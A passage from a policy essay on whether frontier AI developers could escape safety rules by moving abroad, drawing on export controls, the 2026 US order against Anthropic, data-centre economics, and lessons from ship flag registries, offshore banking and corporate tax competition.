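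The president could hold back the chips under the Export Administration Regulations, which treat taking a controlled item out of the country as an export even if the owner doesn't sell it. He could hold back the money and the weights under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president freeze assets and block transactions involving foreign interests if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A relocating company would almost certainly need to deal with foreign suppliers or banks, so the government would have transactions to block. Executives who broke these rules could go to prison.

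A frontier developer could hardly move in secret, because it would have to ship millions of chips and hundreds of employees would know about the plan. Smugglers tend to handle a few thousand chips at a time.

A frontier AI company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Redwood Research thinks the company would then lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. The US government could press chipmakers not to supply the company, because chipmakers depend on American equipment and software. Any bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to turn the company away. If the company left its model weights behind, it would lose an enormous amount of work. If it took them illegally, the sudden appearance of a powerful model without a long training run would reveal the theft.

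Nobody has tested this argument in court. Redwood Research relies on a broad reading of "threat", and it thinks the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs matters little here because tariffs are taxes, not outright restrictions. Its argument also depends on predicting what a president would want to do, although it is probably right that few would let a leading developer leave.

### The order against Anthropic

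In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could use export controls against a developer. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but thought the flaw was too minor to justify a recall.

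A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the letter most likely relied on a 2018 law that lets the department privately tell a company it needs an export licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular buyers in China, but it had never used the power so broadly.

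The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models.

The order stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners but didn't stop it from leaving the United States, so it doesn't directly test Redwood Research's prediction. It shows that the executive branch can shut down a leading developer's best products within hours. It also gave developers and their foreign customers a reason to want developers based outside the United States.

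### Austria's invitation

On 28 June, after the US curbs on AI access, Austria's government released a letter from Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, asking the European Commission to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports that Pröll did not explain how this could happen and admitted that people would doubt it was possible. Two days later the United States lifted its controls, which removed the most urgent reason for a move.

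Pröll offered Anthropic legal certainty, market access and capital, but not an exemption from the EU AI Act. A company that has just lost its main product to an unexplained order might prefer strict but predictable rules to light ones that a government can change overnight. If other developers felt the same, countries could compete for them without weakening any safety standard.

Europe would still struggle to protect a company from the US government. An opinion article in The Recursive points out that a developer in Europe would continue to rely on American chips and cloud companies.

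### Seat and staff

Larkspur, the hypothetical developer from earlier, could change its legal seat with some paperwork, but moving its real headquarters could make chips harder to get. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule that took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the chips are for a qualifying company whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are in the United States. Larkspur's suppliers could send chips to its data centre in Brazil without a licence while its headquarters were in San Francisco, but would need one if it moved its headquarters to its island.

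Researchers can move more easily than anything else a developer has. Redwood Research accepts that the government probably couldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own savings, but doubts they could remember enough to compete with their former companies.

A developer could also stay American and open a research office abroad. This is risky because the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. If Larkspur had staffed a laboratory in Buenos Aires with Argentines, a similar order would have cut them off from the company's best models while their American colleagues kept working.

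### Where the chips are

Computing power is heavily concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts the European Union's share of the world's total at less than 5% in 2025. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana.

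Ownership is just as concentrated. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A developer that rents chips abroad may still be renting from a company subject to US law.

There is little sign so far that data centres are leaving the US. TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* reports that 15 of the 20 largest data centre markets are American, and that Tokyo and Sydney have dropped out of the top 20 since last year.

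Developers are building abroad, though. OpenAI's best-known foreign project, Stargate UAE, is a planned cluster in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a typical nuclear power plant. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the cluster is part of a larger campus that could eventually use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. OpenAI has also signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) adds that funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

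The project faces a military threat that no exemption could remove. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that after Iran named the campus as a target, the UAE decided to replace it with a network of smaller, hardened sites.

### What companies look for in a site

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries, not including Argentina. In the United States, the data centre would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that value different setbacks would destroy.

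| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |

Delay is expensive because a site at full capacity brings in nearly $200 million in revenue each month. It also postpones a developer's next model, which can be built sooner with more computing power. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The three researchers warn that their figures rest on contestable assumptions and note that a 100-megawatt site is no longer large enough to train a frontier model.

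If these estimates are roughly right, many safety exemptions would do little to attract a data centre. A safety law that cost the operator of such a site $5 million a year in staff and paperwork would add up to $60 million over the model's 12 years, about as much as opening one month late. Larkspur would do better to choose whichever country could connect it to the grid soonest.

By contrast, a country would have something valuable to offer if it waived a safety rule that slowed construction. The proposal by Trager and colleagues would require a licence for large data centres. If a regulator took six months to grant one and the developer couldn't build in the meantime, the delay would cost $353 million.

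The American position also depends on speed. In the model, the United States ranks second to the UAE, but a further one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, India and Canada as well. Local opposition could cause such a delay. *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) cites a count in which voters chose to limit development in 52 of 53 ballot measures on data centres up to November 2026. The UAE would fall about 8% behind the United States in the model if a long war delayed construction by a year and raised insurance and shipping costs.

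A country with plenty of land and power still needs chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that chip production now limits how fast companies can expand, and that the shortage gives the United States more leverage over who gets chips.

### Customers who stay put

Customers mostly stay where they are, so companies build some data centres abroad to serve them, whatever the host country's AI laws. In Bragg's article, her colleague Ina Fried comments that companies often need foreign sites to provide fast, reliable service and to comply with laws that require them to process data in a particular region. A developer with millions of users in South America might build there even if Argentina regulated AI strictly. In that case, Argentina would gain nothing from its exemption, because the developer would have invested anyway.

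Such a site would mainly run finished models. Training doesn't need to be near customers, so a developer can choose its location more freely. But a developer that trains in one country and sells in another needs its home government's cooperation, and the June order showed that the United States can cut an American company off from its foreign customers.

### Measures that keep AI at home

On 20 November 2026, President Trump said that American companies building AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He told reporters he would not allow such projects because China would "take all of them". He gave no details of how he would enforce this and said he had not yet told his own officials, according to the Associated Press's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026).

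Bragg points out that Congress holds the power to impose federal taxes. Trump could more easily stop these projects by restricting chip exports, which he already has the power to do. But the chip rule that took effect the day before he spoke makes it easier for American companies than for foreign ones to build in Brazil or Malaysia. A developer deciding where to put its next data centre would have trouble telling which policy will last.

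The same rule formally removed the previous administration's export classification for model weights. Without that classification, one-off orders like the one Anthropic received are a likely way for Washington to keep weights in the country.

Chinese developers face restrictions from two governments. China has drafted export controls on AI technologies, which could make it harder for its companies to take their work abroad. The American rule also requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is low, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop companies getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.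 A Chinese developer that wanted to train a model in Patagonia on American chips would therefore probably need a US licence.

Smugglers do get chips past export controls. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. A determined host country might get many chips this way over several years, but smuggled chips would be a poor basis for a company that wanted to sell openly to banks and hospitals.

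### What the relocation argument leaves out

Redwood Research mainly considers a company that wants to escape the US government altogether. A developer that only wants lighter rules for training can remain a US company and put its next data centre in a country that offers them. No single project would look like a departure, even if half of the company's computing power eventually ended up abroad. Redwood Research expects the government to resist a gradual move too. It notes that a Biden administration rule, since rescinded, required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

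For now, though, an American developer would gain little by training abroad, because the United States has no federal safety law on training. A developer can have much the same freedom in Texas as in Patagonia, with quicker access to chips and no need for an export licence. That would change if Congress passed a strict law that applied only to training on American soil, but not if the law covered American companies wherever they trained.

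A new company in Abu Dhabi would not have to move its headquarters or smuggle model weights out of the United States. It would face fewer legal constraints than Larkspur but have more trouble getting chips. American export controls reach many advanced chips made in other countries, and the November rule's exclusion for American companies would not cover it. It could rent computing power from an American cloud company, but it would then depend on the United States.

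The US government might also let a company leave. Redwood Research concedes that the Trump administration has been fairly lenient about chip exports, but thinks it would be stricter with a departing developer. Chip exports earn money for American companies, whereas the country would gain almost nothing from losing a developer. That seems right for a whole company, but it is less convincing for a single data centre in a friendly country, which could bring an American developer cheap power and foreign capital.

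The federal government has even less reason to stop a developer from moving between American states, and export controls don't apply to such a move. Larkspur could leave San Francisco for Texas, much as Palantir left Denver for Miami. California's SB 53 would still apply, but fewer of the company's offices and employees would be within the state's reach when it tried to enforce the law. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that fast data centre construction in America happens mainly in places like Texas, not California, so moving might also save a developer time.

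Finally, a developer doesn't have to move for its model to end up in a lax jurisdiction. Once it publishes a model's weights, people in any country can download and run them. A host that promised not to regulate AI could attract companies that adapt such models, perhaps by removing their safeguards. These companies might not bring the host much investment, since running a copy takes far less hardware than training the model, but they could still cause a lot of harm.

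### Which kinds of arbitrage are realistic

An American frontier developer could not realistically move to another country against its government's wishes. It could move to another state, or build a data centre abroad if the US government allowed the chips to go there. Smaller companies can already run downloadable models wherever the rules suit them.

For a host like Argentina, the data centre is the main benefit, but s includes only the expected benefit that the exemption adds. Suppose a data centre would be worth $1 billion to Argentina, and cheap power and tax breaks already give the country a 20% chance of getting it. If a promise not to regulate AI raises that chance to 22%, s is 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million. In the earlier example of a model trained in Patagonia, Argentina's share of the expected harm would be a little under $60 million, so the promise would not be worth making.

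But if other countries' safety rules delayed construction for months, the same promise might raise Argentina's chance to 40%. Then s would be $200 million, and a government that cared only about its own citizens would have good reason to grant the exemption.

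## Open ship registries and what happened to standards

Larkspur could move its legal seat to an island by filing some paperwork, and shipowners have been able to change where their ships are registered in much the same way for about a century. An open registry is a ship register that accepts vessels whose owners have no real tie to the country. Trade unions call most open registries flags of convenience. Dozens of countries have run one, and the older maritime countries have lost much of their fleets to them, so the history of open registries is a good test of whether governments lower their standards when others do.

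### Panama and Liberia

*Second Registers* (Carlisle 2009) dates the first open registry to 1919, when Panama began to register foreign-owned ships. American law had recently become stricter about sailors' hours, food and lifeboats, and owners could escape it by changing flags. Liberia followed in 1948 with a registry run by a company that Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, had set up. The Liberian government received a quarter of the revenue. About twenty years later, Liberia's register overtook Britain's as the world's largest.

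Panama and Liberia charged fees for registration and tonnage, but little or no income tax on owners' profits or sailors' wages. They also let owners hire crews from anywhere. On Norwegian-flagged ships in the 1980s, crews accounted for 25% of running costs, so hiring in the Philippines instead of Norway saved a lot of money. In 1999 the American company SeaLand was saving up to $3.5 million a year on each ship it kept under a foreign flag.

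Owners could also save on maintenance, because international safety agreements leave enforcement to the flag state and many open registries employed no inspectors.

Many owners also limit what they would have to pay after an accident. Vuillemey (2020), in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, examined the ownership of nearly 30,000 large ships and found that 90% of the companies that legally owned them had only one ship. If a tanker owned by such a company causes $1 billion in damage, the company may have no assets except the wreck to compensate victims. An AI developer could limit its liability in a similar way by training its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets.

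The success of Panama and Liberia attracted competitors. Cyprus opened a registry in 1964, Singapore in 1966, Malta in 1973 and the Bahamas in 1976. According to Carlisle, these newcomers offered even more inducements than the first registries. At least 14 more registries opened in the two decades after the mid-1980s, some of them in countries without seaports, including Bolivia and Mongolia.

Open registries' share of the world's fleet depends on which countries are counted. Vuillemey first uses a list from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a group of unions that campaigns against flags of convenience. The listed countries' share of world tonnage rose from 30% in 1980 to 55% in 2019. When he adds 15 other countries with open registries, the share rises from 42% to 75% over the same period. For container ships, it rose from 20% to 82%.

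*Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, reports that at the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million tons, those in Panama 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands 318 million. These three registries held about 45% of the world's capacity. Greek, Chinese and Japanese companies own the most ships.

Vuillemey also tested whether owners change flags to save money, using the histories of 1,715 large ships from construction to scrapping or loss. Owners were more likely to switch to a flag of convenience when freight rates were low and they most needed to cut costs. In the three months after losing a ship at sea, a company was also more likely to move its other ships to flags on the ITF list. This second result is weaker and disappears under the broader definition of a flag of convenience.

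### Why the law did not stop it

In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission proposed that a ship should have a "genuine link" to the country whose flag it flies. Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea now requires this link. Article 94 also requires the flag state to exercise effective control over its ships and follow generally accepted international rules on safety.

But nobody defined the link. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) explains in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’* that the commission left the term open because countries' registration rules differed so much. A common proposal, requiring people or companies based in the flag state to own most of the ship, would have ended open registries. In 1986, a separate United Nations convention required some tie through ownership or crew, as well as a competent maritime administration. It needs 40 member countries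 with a quarter of the world's tonnage to come into force, and it has never done so.

An international court then took away most of the force the genuine link had. In a dispute over the tanker *Saiga*, Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's registration in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines because the ship had no genuine link with that country. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in 1999. It held that the purpose of the link was to help flag states carry out their duties, and that other countries could not use its absence to challenge a registration. A country that suspects a flag state of neglecting its ships can report it under Article 94, but the flag state itself conducts the investigation.

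Cavalcanti de Mello Filho points out that a contrary ruling could have had grave consequences for the industry, since most of the world's tonnage is in open registries. He also doubts that requiring a stricter link would have improved safety much. The Marshall Islands has few resources of its own, yet it supervises ships through private inspection companies and offices in shipping centres, and it can strike substandard ships off the register. A Greek-owned ship's obvious link with the Greek register does not prove that anybody has checked its lifeboats. By the same reasoning, forcing Larkspur to employ a hundred people on its island would not make the island better at judging AI models.

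### How the older maritime countries responded

Norway's fleet shrank from 34.5 million tons of carrying capacity in 1983 to 10.7 million in 1987, and the number of Norwegian merchant seamen fell from 18,500 to 9,500. The Labour government responded with a second register, which flew the Norwegian flag but let owners employ foreign crews. Between 1984 and 1998, eleven countries set up registers of this kind, either at home or in a dependency such as the Isle of Man. The table, based on Carlisle, shows some of the registers' terms and how much of each country's fleet sailed under foreign flags in 1997 and 2007.

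| Second register | Some of its terms | Under foreign flags, 1997 | Under foreign flags, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (1987) | Foreign crews | 42% | 71% |
| Denmark (1989) | No personal income tax, from 1996 | 43% | 55% |
| Germany (1989) | Foreign crews at their own countries' pay | 66% | 85% |
| France, in Kerguelen (1989) | Only 35% of the crew had to be French | 44% | 52% |
| Spain, in the Canary Islands (1992) | Up to half the crew from outside the EU | 81% | 79% |
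| Italy (1998) | Profit tax of 7.4% instead of about 50% | 36% | 28% |

This is direct evidence that governments matched each other, responding at first to Panama and Liberia but soon to their neighbours as well. In 1995 the chairman of the Italian shipowners' association, Aldo Grimaldi, complained that existing second registers gave shipowners in Norway, Denmark, Britain and Germany a competitive edge. Italy created its own three years later. Some countries also relaxed the crewing and labour rules on their main registers, according to Seafarers' Rights International's *History and role of the Flag State*.

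The results resemble the two-country game, in which a country that lowers its standards to match its rival still loses, but less than it would by keeping them. Norway's second register was popular at first, and by late 1994 it held about 70% of Norwegian-owned ships. By 2007, only 28% of the Norwegian-owned fleet was in either of the country's registers. Norway had given up its crewing rules for ships in the second register and still lost most of the fleet. It might have lost even more without that register, which contemporaries credited with preventing an economic disaster.

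Not all seafarers were worse off. A shipping analyst whom Carlisle cites found in 1992 that Denmark had increased both its registered fleet and the number of Danes working on it. Belgian unions supported an arrangement to register Belgian ships in Luxembourg. A job on a Norwegian ship was an opportunity for a Filipino sailor, even at a wage no Norwegian would accept. Developing countries now supply most of the world's seafarers.

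### Safety under different flags

Liberia's reputation suffered when three ships flying its flag were wrecked and spilled their oil: the *Torrey Canyon* off Britain in 1967, the *Argo Merchant* off Nantucket in 1976 and the *Amoco Cadiz* off France in 1978. But Liberia had the largest fleet in the world, so it would have had more wrecks than other countries even if its ships had been just as safe.

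In *Flag states and safety*, Alderton and Winchester (2002) compared accident rates across flags. They took 3,194 accidents to cargo-carrying ships between 1997 and 1999, divided each flag's yearly total by the number of ships in its fleet, and averaged the three years. Flags of convenience had a worse record than national flags or second registers, although there were too few second registers for their rate to differ significantly from the others. Flags of convenience also varied considerably. The newer, faster-growing ones were the most likely to do badly, which Alderton and Winchester attributed to the way these registries pursued profit.

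Accident rates cannot separate the effect of a lax registry from the effect of the ships it attracts. If owners register their oldest ships in Cambodia, its fleet will have a higher accident rate even if its inspectors are as good as Denmark's. The two effects are hard to separate in practice because a registry may attract old ships by not inspecting them.

Some owners seem to have wanted less inspection. In 1993 the Isle of Man was the cheapest register for large tankers, and it required ships to be safe and well maintained. Panama and Liberia cost more but had far more tonnage. Carlisle concludes that many owners were willing to pay extra for weaker regulation. Owners may also have stayed with Panama and Liberia out of habit, since both registries had a head start of several decades.

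Since then, strict registries have found it easier to attract ships. The Marshall Islands register, which opened in 1992 and gained a reputation for quality, grew from 18 million tons in 2002 to 318 million in 2026. Liberia became more selective in the early 2000s to improve its ranking with port inspectors, and its growth slowed for a time and then recovered. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reported how flags scored on 19 criteria chosen by the International Chamber of Shipping, an industry association. The five largest open registries (Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas) each had at most one negative mark. The criteria include how many treaties a country has ratified, which is easier to improve than the condition of its ships.

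Panama lost business by making some of its improvements. European port inspectors put flags on a white, grey or black list according to how often they detain each flag's ships, and in 2025 Panama was on the grey list. That year, Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reported that Panama had expelled ships carrying sanctioned oil and set new age limits, and that its fleet had shrunk by 1.9%. Panama has since returned to the white list, losing about 5% of its tonnage in the process, according to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three*. In the exemption inequality, Panama gave up some s to reduce m.

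*Flagging Standards* (DeSombre, 2006) describes the change in shipping standards as a race to the middle. Open registries raised their standards under pressure from other countries, unions and international organisations, while the older maritime countries lowered theirs somewhat through second registers. This account fits the largest registries well, but some registries are still far below the middle. Between 2008 and 2018, European inspectors detained ships from some of the best flags in about 1% of inspections, and ships from some of the worst in 16%.

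Ships also tend to move down this scale as they age. Vuillemey found that each time an owner changed a ship's flag, the new flag state had on average ratified fewer maritime conventions than the last. The sharpest drop often comes at the end, when owners sell a ship to a middleman who registers it under a new flag for its last voyage. That voyage is usually to a beach in Bangladesh, India or Pakistan, where workers break the ship up. Hardly any owners did this in the early 2000s, but by 2019, 55% of the large ships broken up had changed flags this way. Palau, with fewer than 20,000 people, supplied most of those last flags.

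Since the end of 2018, the European Union has required large commercial ships under EU flags to go to approved recycling yards, to prevent dangerous scrapping. But an owner can avoid the rule by switching the ship to a non-EU flag first. A frontier AI law that depended on where a developer was incorporated would have the same weakness, which SB 53 avoids.

### Why safety recovered and taxes and wages did not

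Safety improved in the big open registries, but second registers made lower taxes and foreign crews normal in the countries that had once resisted both. Germany's second register was still on the ITF's list of flags of convenience in 2025. The most important difference between the two cases is probably who suffers from a low standard and what they can do about it.

A tanker that breaks up near Rotterdam pollutes the Dutch coast, so the Netherlands has a strong reason to inspect foreign tankers. It can detain a bad one when it docks, which costs the owner money and makes a disreputable flag less attractive. Port inspections of this kind were probably a major cause of the recovery, though ships themselves also improved over the same period. If a Norwegian owner moves a tanker to the Liberian registry to save tax, Norway loses the revenue, but the Netherlands loses nothing and Dutch importers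 may even pay less for freight.

Inspectors also had international safety conventions to apply, whatever flag a ship flew. They had no agreed minimum tax rate to enforce, and inspecting a ship in port would not have shown whether its owner had paid enough tax.

Labour standards fall somewhere between the two. International conventions set minimum conditions for sailors, and port inspectors can act against the worst treatment. Unions have also imposed costs on shipowners. In the 1990s, dockworkers in the Danish port of Aarhus boycotted the *Sea Nordic*, a ship in Germany's second register, and it had to leave half loaded. Its owners later signed a union agreement and paid about $100,000, partly in back pay. Such pressure can raise the lowest wages, but it has not restored the rule that Norwegian ships must have Norwegian crews.

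Testing a released AI model is most like inspecting a ship for safety, because the importing country is exposed to the danger and can examine the product. Security during training is more like tax in one respect, because the importing country can't check it by examining the product.

### Sanctioned oil and false flags

Fear of losing port access has little effect on owners who already avoid strict ports. Since late 2022, when Western governments capped the price of Russian oil, a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers has grown to carry oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz of about 600 such tankers, or 17% of the world's tanker fleet, which have been involved in more than 50 incidents. They typically stay out of other countries' internal waters, where officials could inspect them, and often transfer their oil from ship to ship at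 sea.

When the large open registries expelled these tankers, smaller ones took them in. Gabon had authorised a company in the United Arab Emirates to run its register in 2018, and by 2024 the register was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. The EU and Britain sanctioned the company in July 2025. Comoros, whose flag was also linked to the trade, withdrew its private operators' authority to register ships.

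Some operators now register ships without a government's permission. OFAC's *Iranian Shadow Fleet Reliance on False Flags for Sanctions Evasion* (2026), an alert from the US Treasury's sanctions office, describes a network that began by registering ships legitimately for Dominica, Guyana, Eswatini and Nicaragua. Those countries cut ties with the network, but in several cases it kept issuing their flags long after they had publicly called the registrations fraudulent. Other operators copy a real registry's website.

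The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has identified 587 ships under false flags, according to Schuler's *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (2026). FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026) cites a narrower count by the data company Kpler, which found 354 ships at risk of using false flags in October 2026, up from 157 in November 2025. IMO members are working on registration guidelines, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) notes that these will not be mandatory.

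A ship with a false flag is legally stateless, so any country may enforce its laws against it, but a country that stops such a ship may soon let it go. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reports that on 13 November 2026, EU forces boarded the tanker *Midag* in the Mediterranean, confirmed that its flag was false, and then let it continue its voyage.

Ships with genuine registrations from permissive countries have more legal protection. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that other governments should be able to disregard a flag if the country behind it knowingly shelters such ships. He thinks the tribunal in the *Saiga* case confused refusing to recognise a flag with declaring the registration invalid. Governments would still have to show that a flag state was unwilling to control its ships, which may be difficult.

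Many tankers carrying Russian oil have switched to Russia's own flag. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reports that 50 of them delivered oil under it in September 2026, up from 22 a year earlier, while the number using false flags fell from 120 to 48. Russia now wants to speed up registration so that its flag can protect more ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia Expedites Vessel Registrations as EU Cracks Down on Shadow Fleet*. Russian warships have begun to escort some of the tankers past the European countries that might board them.

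## Offshore finance and tax competition

Port inspectors can't check whether a shipowner has paid enough tax, and offshore finance poses the same problem on a much larger scale. A company can move a loan or a profit to another country by changing its accounts, which leaves nothing physical to inspect.

An offshore centre offers foreigners lighter rules for business that mostly happens elsewhere. Suppose a bank's staff in London agree to lend $50 million of Pakistani savers' money to a Greek shipping company, and record the loan in the books of the bank's Cayman Islands subsidiary. Cayman rules then determine how much capital the subsidiary must hold against the loan and how much tax it pays on the interest. If the borrower fails, the savers may bear the loss. The Cayman Islands collects a licence fee and takes almost none of the risk. Its h in the exemption inequality is close to zero, so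 even a small s makes light rules worth offering.

### A bank that no supervisor saw whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) was an entire bank structured this way. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded it in 1972, and it eventually operated in about 70 countries. A holding company in Luxembourg owned two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands, and managers in London ran both.

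Luxembourg's supervisors had no authority over the holding company because the law did not treat it as a bank. Nearly all of the group's business was outside Luxembourg. British supervisors watched the London branches but relied on Luxembourg for the rest. Until 1987, different accounting firms audited the Luxembourg and Cayman banks.

A group like this can hide a loss by moving it. If the Cayman bank has lent $1 billion to a company that can't repay, the Luxembourg bank can lend $1 billion to a friendly company, which passes the money to the first borrower to repay its loan. The Cayman accounts then look healthy, and the Luxembourg accounts show a new loan that auditors there have no particular reason to doubt. Only someone who could trace the money through both banks would see that the group had lost $1 billion.

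Supervisors from several countries began to meet about BCCI in the late 1980s, but each still depended on what the others could find out. In June 1991 the auditor Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that it had found massive fraud, and on 5 July regulators in several countries shut the bank. Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown concluded in a 1992 report to the US Senate that BCCI had split up its structure, records, audits and regulators to escape control.

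The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors from leading economies agree on common standards, said in 1983 that a bank's home supervisor should oversee the whole group, but nobody had to check that the home supervisor could do so. In 1992 the committee added minimum standards. A capable home authority must supervise every international bank using the group's combined accounts, and must have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. A bank needs consent from both its home supervisor and the host country's before it opens an office abroad. If the host supervisor doubts that these standards are met, it can restrict the bank or keep it out.

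That last power gave banks a reason to want a competent supervisor at home. In 1995 the European Union also required banks to have their head office in the country where they were registered, which ruled out arrangements like BCCI's, which was registered in Luxembourg but managed from London.

### Whether banks seek out lighter rules

BCCI was a fraud, so its case is weak evidence of how ordinary banks behave. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) tracked the loans and other claims that banks from 26 countries held in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. They compared the growth of these claims with survey data on each country's banking rules, allowing for income, distance, language and the quality of legal institutions.

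Money tended to flow towards lighter regulation. Other things equal, claims on the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than claims on the country with the most, a large difference given the average growth rate of 2.9%. When a country's capital rules were one standard deviation stricter, its own banks' foreign claims grew 1.05 points faster, and foreign banks' claims on it grew 0.77 points more slowly. Houston and colleagues accept that governments might have changed their rules in response to capital flows, though the pattern held in several checks designed to rule this out.

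Lax rules had a far stronger effect where the recipient country protected property and creditors well than where institutions were weak. Argentina's Súper RIGI bill, with its thirty-year guarantees and foreign arbitration, looks like an attempt to offer investors protection they might not trust the country's ordinary institutions to provide.

Houston and colleagues say their results suggest a possible race to the bottom. But they also report that most countries tightened their restrictions on banks' activities between 1999 and 2006, so on this measure at least, governments were mostly not racing to loosen their rules, even though banks were practising arbitrage.

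Banks can still respond to strict rules at home by taking more risk abroad. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, examined lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks that faced tighter restrictions on their activities at home had lower lending standards abroad, and so, to a lesser degree, did banks that faced higher capital requirements. But looser rules could have the same effect, since banks from countries that made it easy to open a new bank also lowered their standards abroad, perhaps because competition had reduced their profits at home.

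The effects were stronger when the home country supervised its banks less efficiently. A strict rule can therefore push risk into other countries if nobody supervises the bank's activities there. Supervision of the whole banking group is meant to solve this problem.

Karolyi, who studied cross-border bank takeovers with Alvaro Taboada, concludes that not all regulatory arbitrage is a cause for concern. For example, a well-run bank from a country with strict rules might improve a badly run bank that it buys in a country with lax rules.

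### Whether governments answer one another's tax cuts

Corporate tax offers better evidence that governments respond to each other. The global average statutory rate fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018. *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) used data from 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999 to estimate how each country's rate depended on the others'. It found that governments competed over both the statutory rate, which influences where companies report their profits, and the effective tax on additional investment, which influences how much they invest.

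Countries responded to each other's tax rates only if they had no capital controls. This suggests that they were competing, because governments that were merely following a fashion for low taxes would probably have done so with or without the controls. In the model, the removal of capital controls explains almost all of the fall in rates. Some governments were also open about competing. In 2010 Britain's new coalition announced that it wanted the most competitive corporate tax in the G20, and it cut the rate from 28% to 20% over the next five years.

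However, Devereux and Loretz (2012) point out in *What do we know about corporate tax competition?* that countries have not cut their taxes on capital to zero, even though the simplest theory predicts this for small countries competing for perfectly mobile capital. Devereux adds in *Tax Competition* that corporate tax revenue has generally not fallen as a share of GDP, possibly because profits have risen. Nobody knows what rates governments would have chosen without competition, so it is hard to say how much competition has lowered them.

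Devereux and Loretz find the strongest evidence of competition in the European Union, where small countries seem to lead. Small countries have less revenue to lose. If a country whose companies already earn $1 billion there cuts its tax rate from 30% to 10%, it loses $200 million, which it can recover by attracting $2 billion in foreign profits. A country whose companies earn $500 billion would have to attract $1 trillion. Similarly, a country with no frontier developers gives up very little by promising not to regulate them.

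Governments also compete on tax without cutting the statutory rate. *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* (2025) estimates that cuts in statutory rates lowered the average effective rate in the EU by 0.9 percentage points, and that changes in what counts as taxable profit lowered it by another 0.6. Comparing only statutory rates would therefore miss two-fifths of the reduction. A government competing for AI developers could similarly keep its testing rule but narrow the list of models that the rule covers.

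### Profits without people

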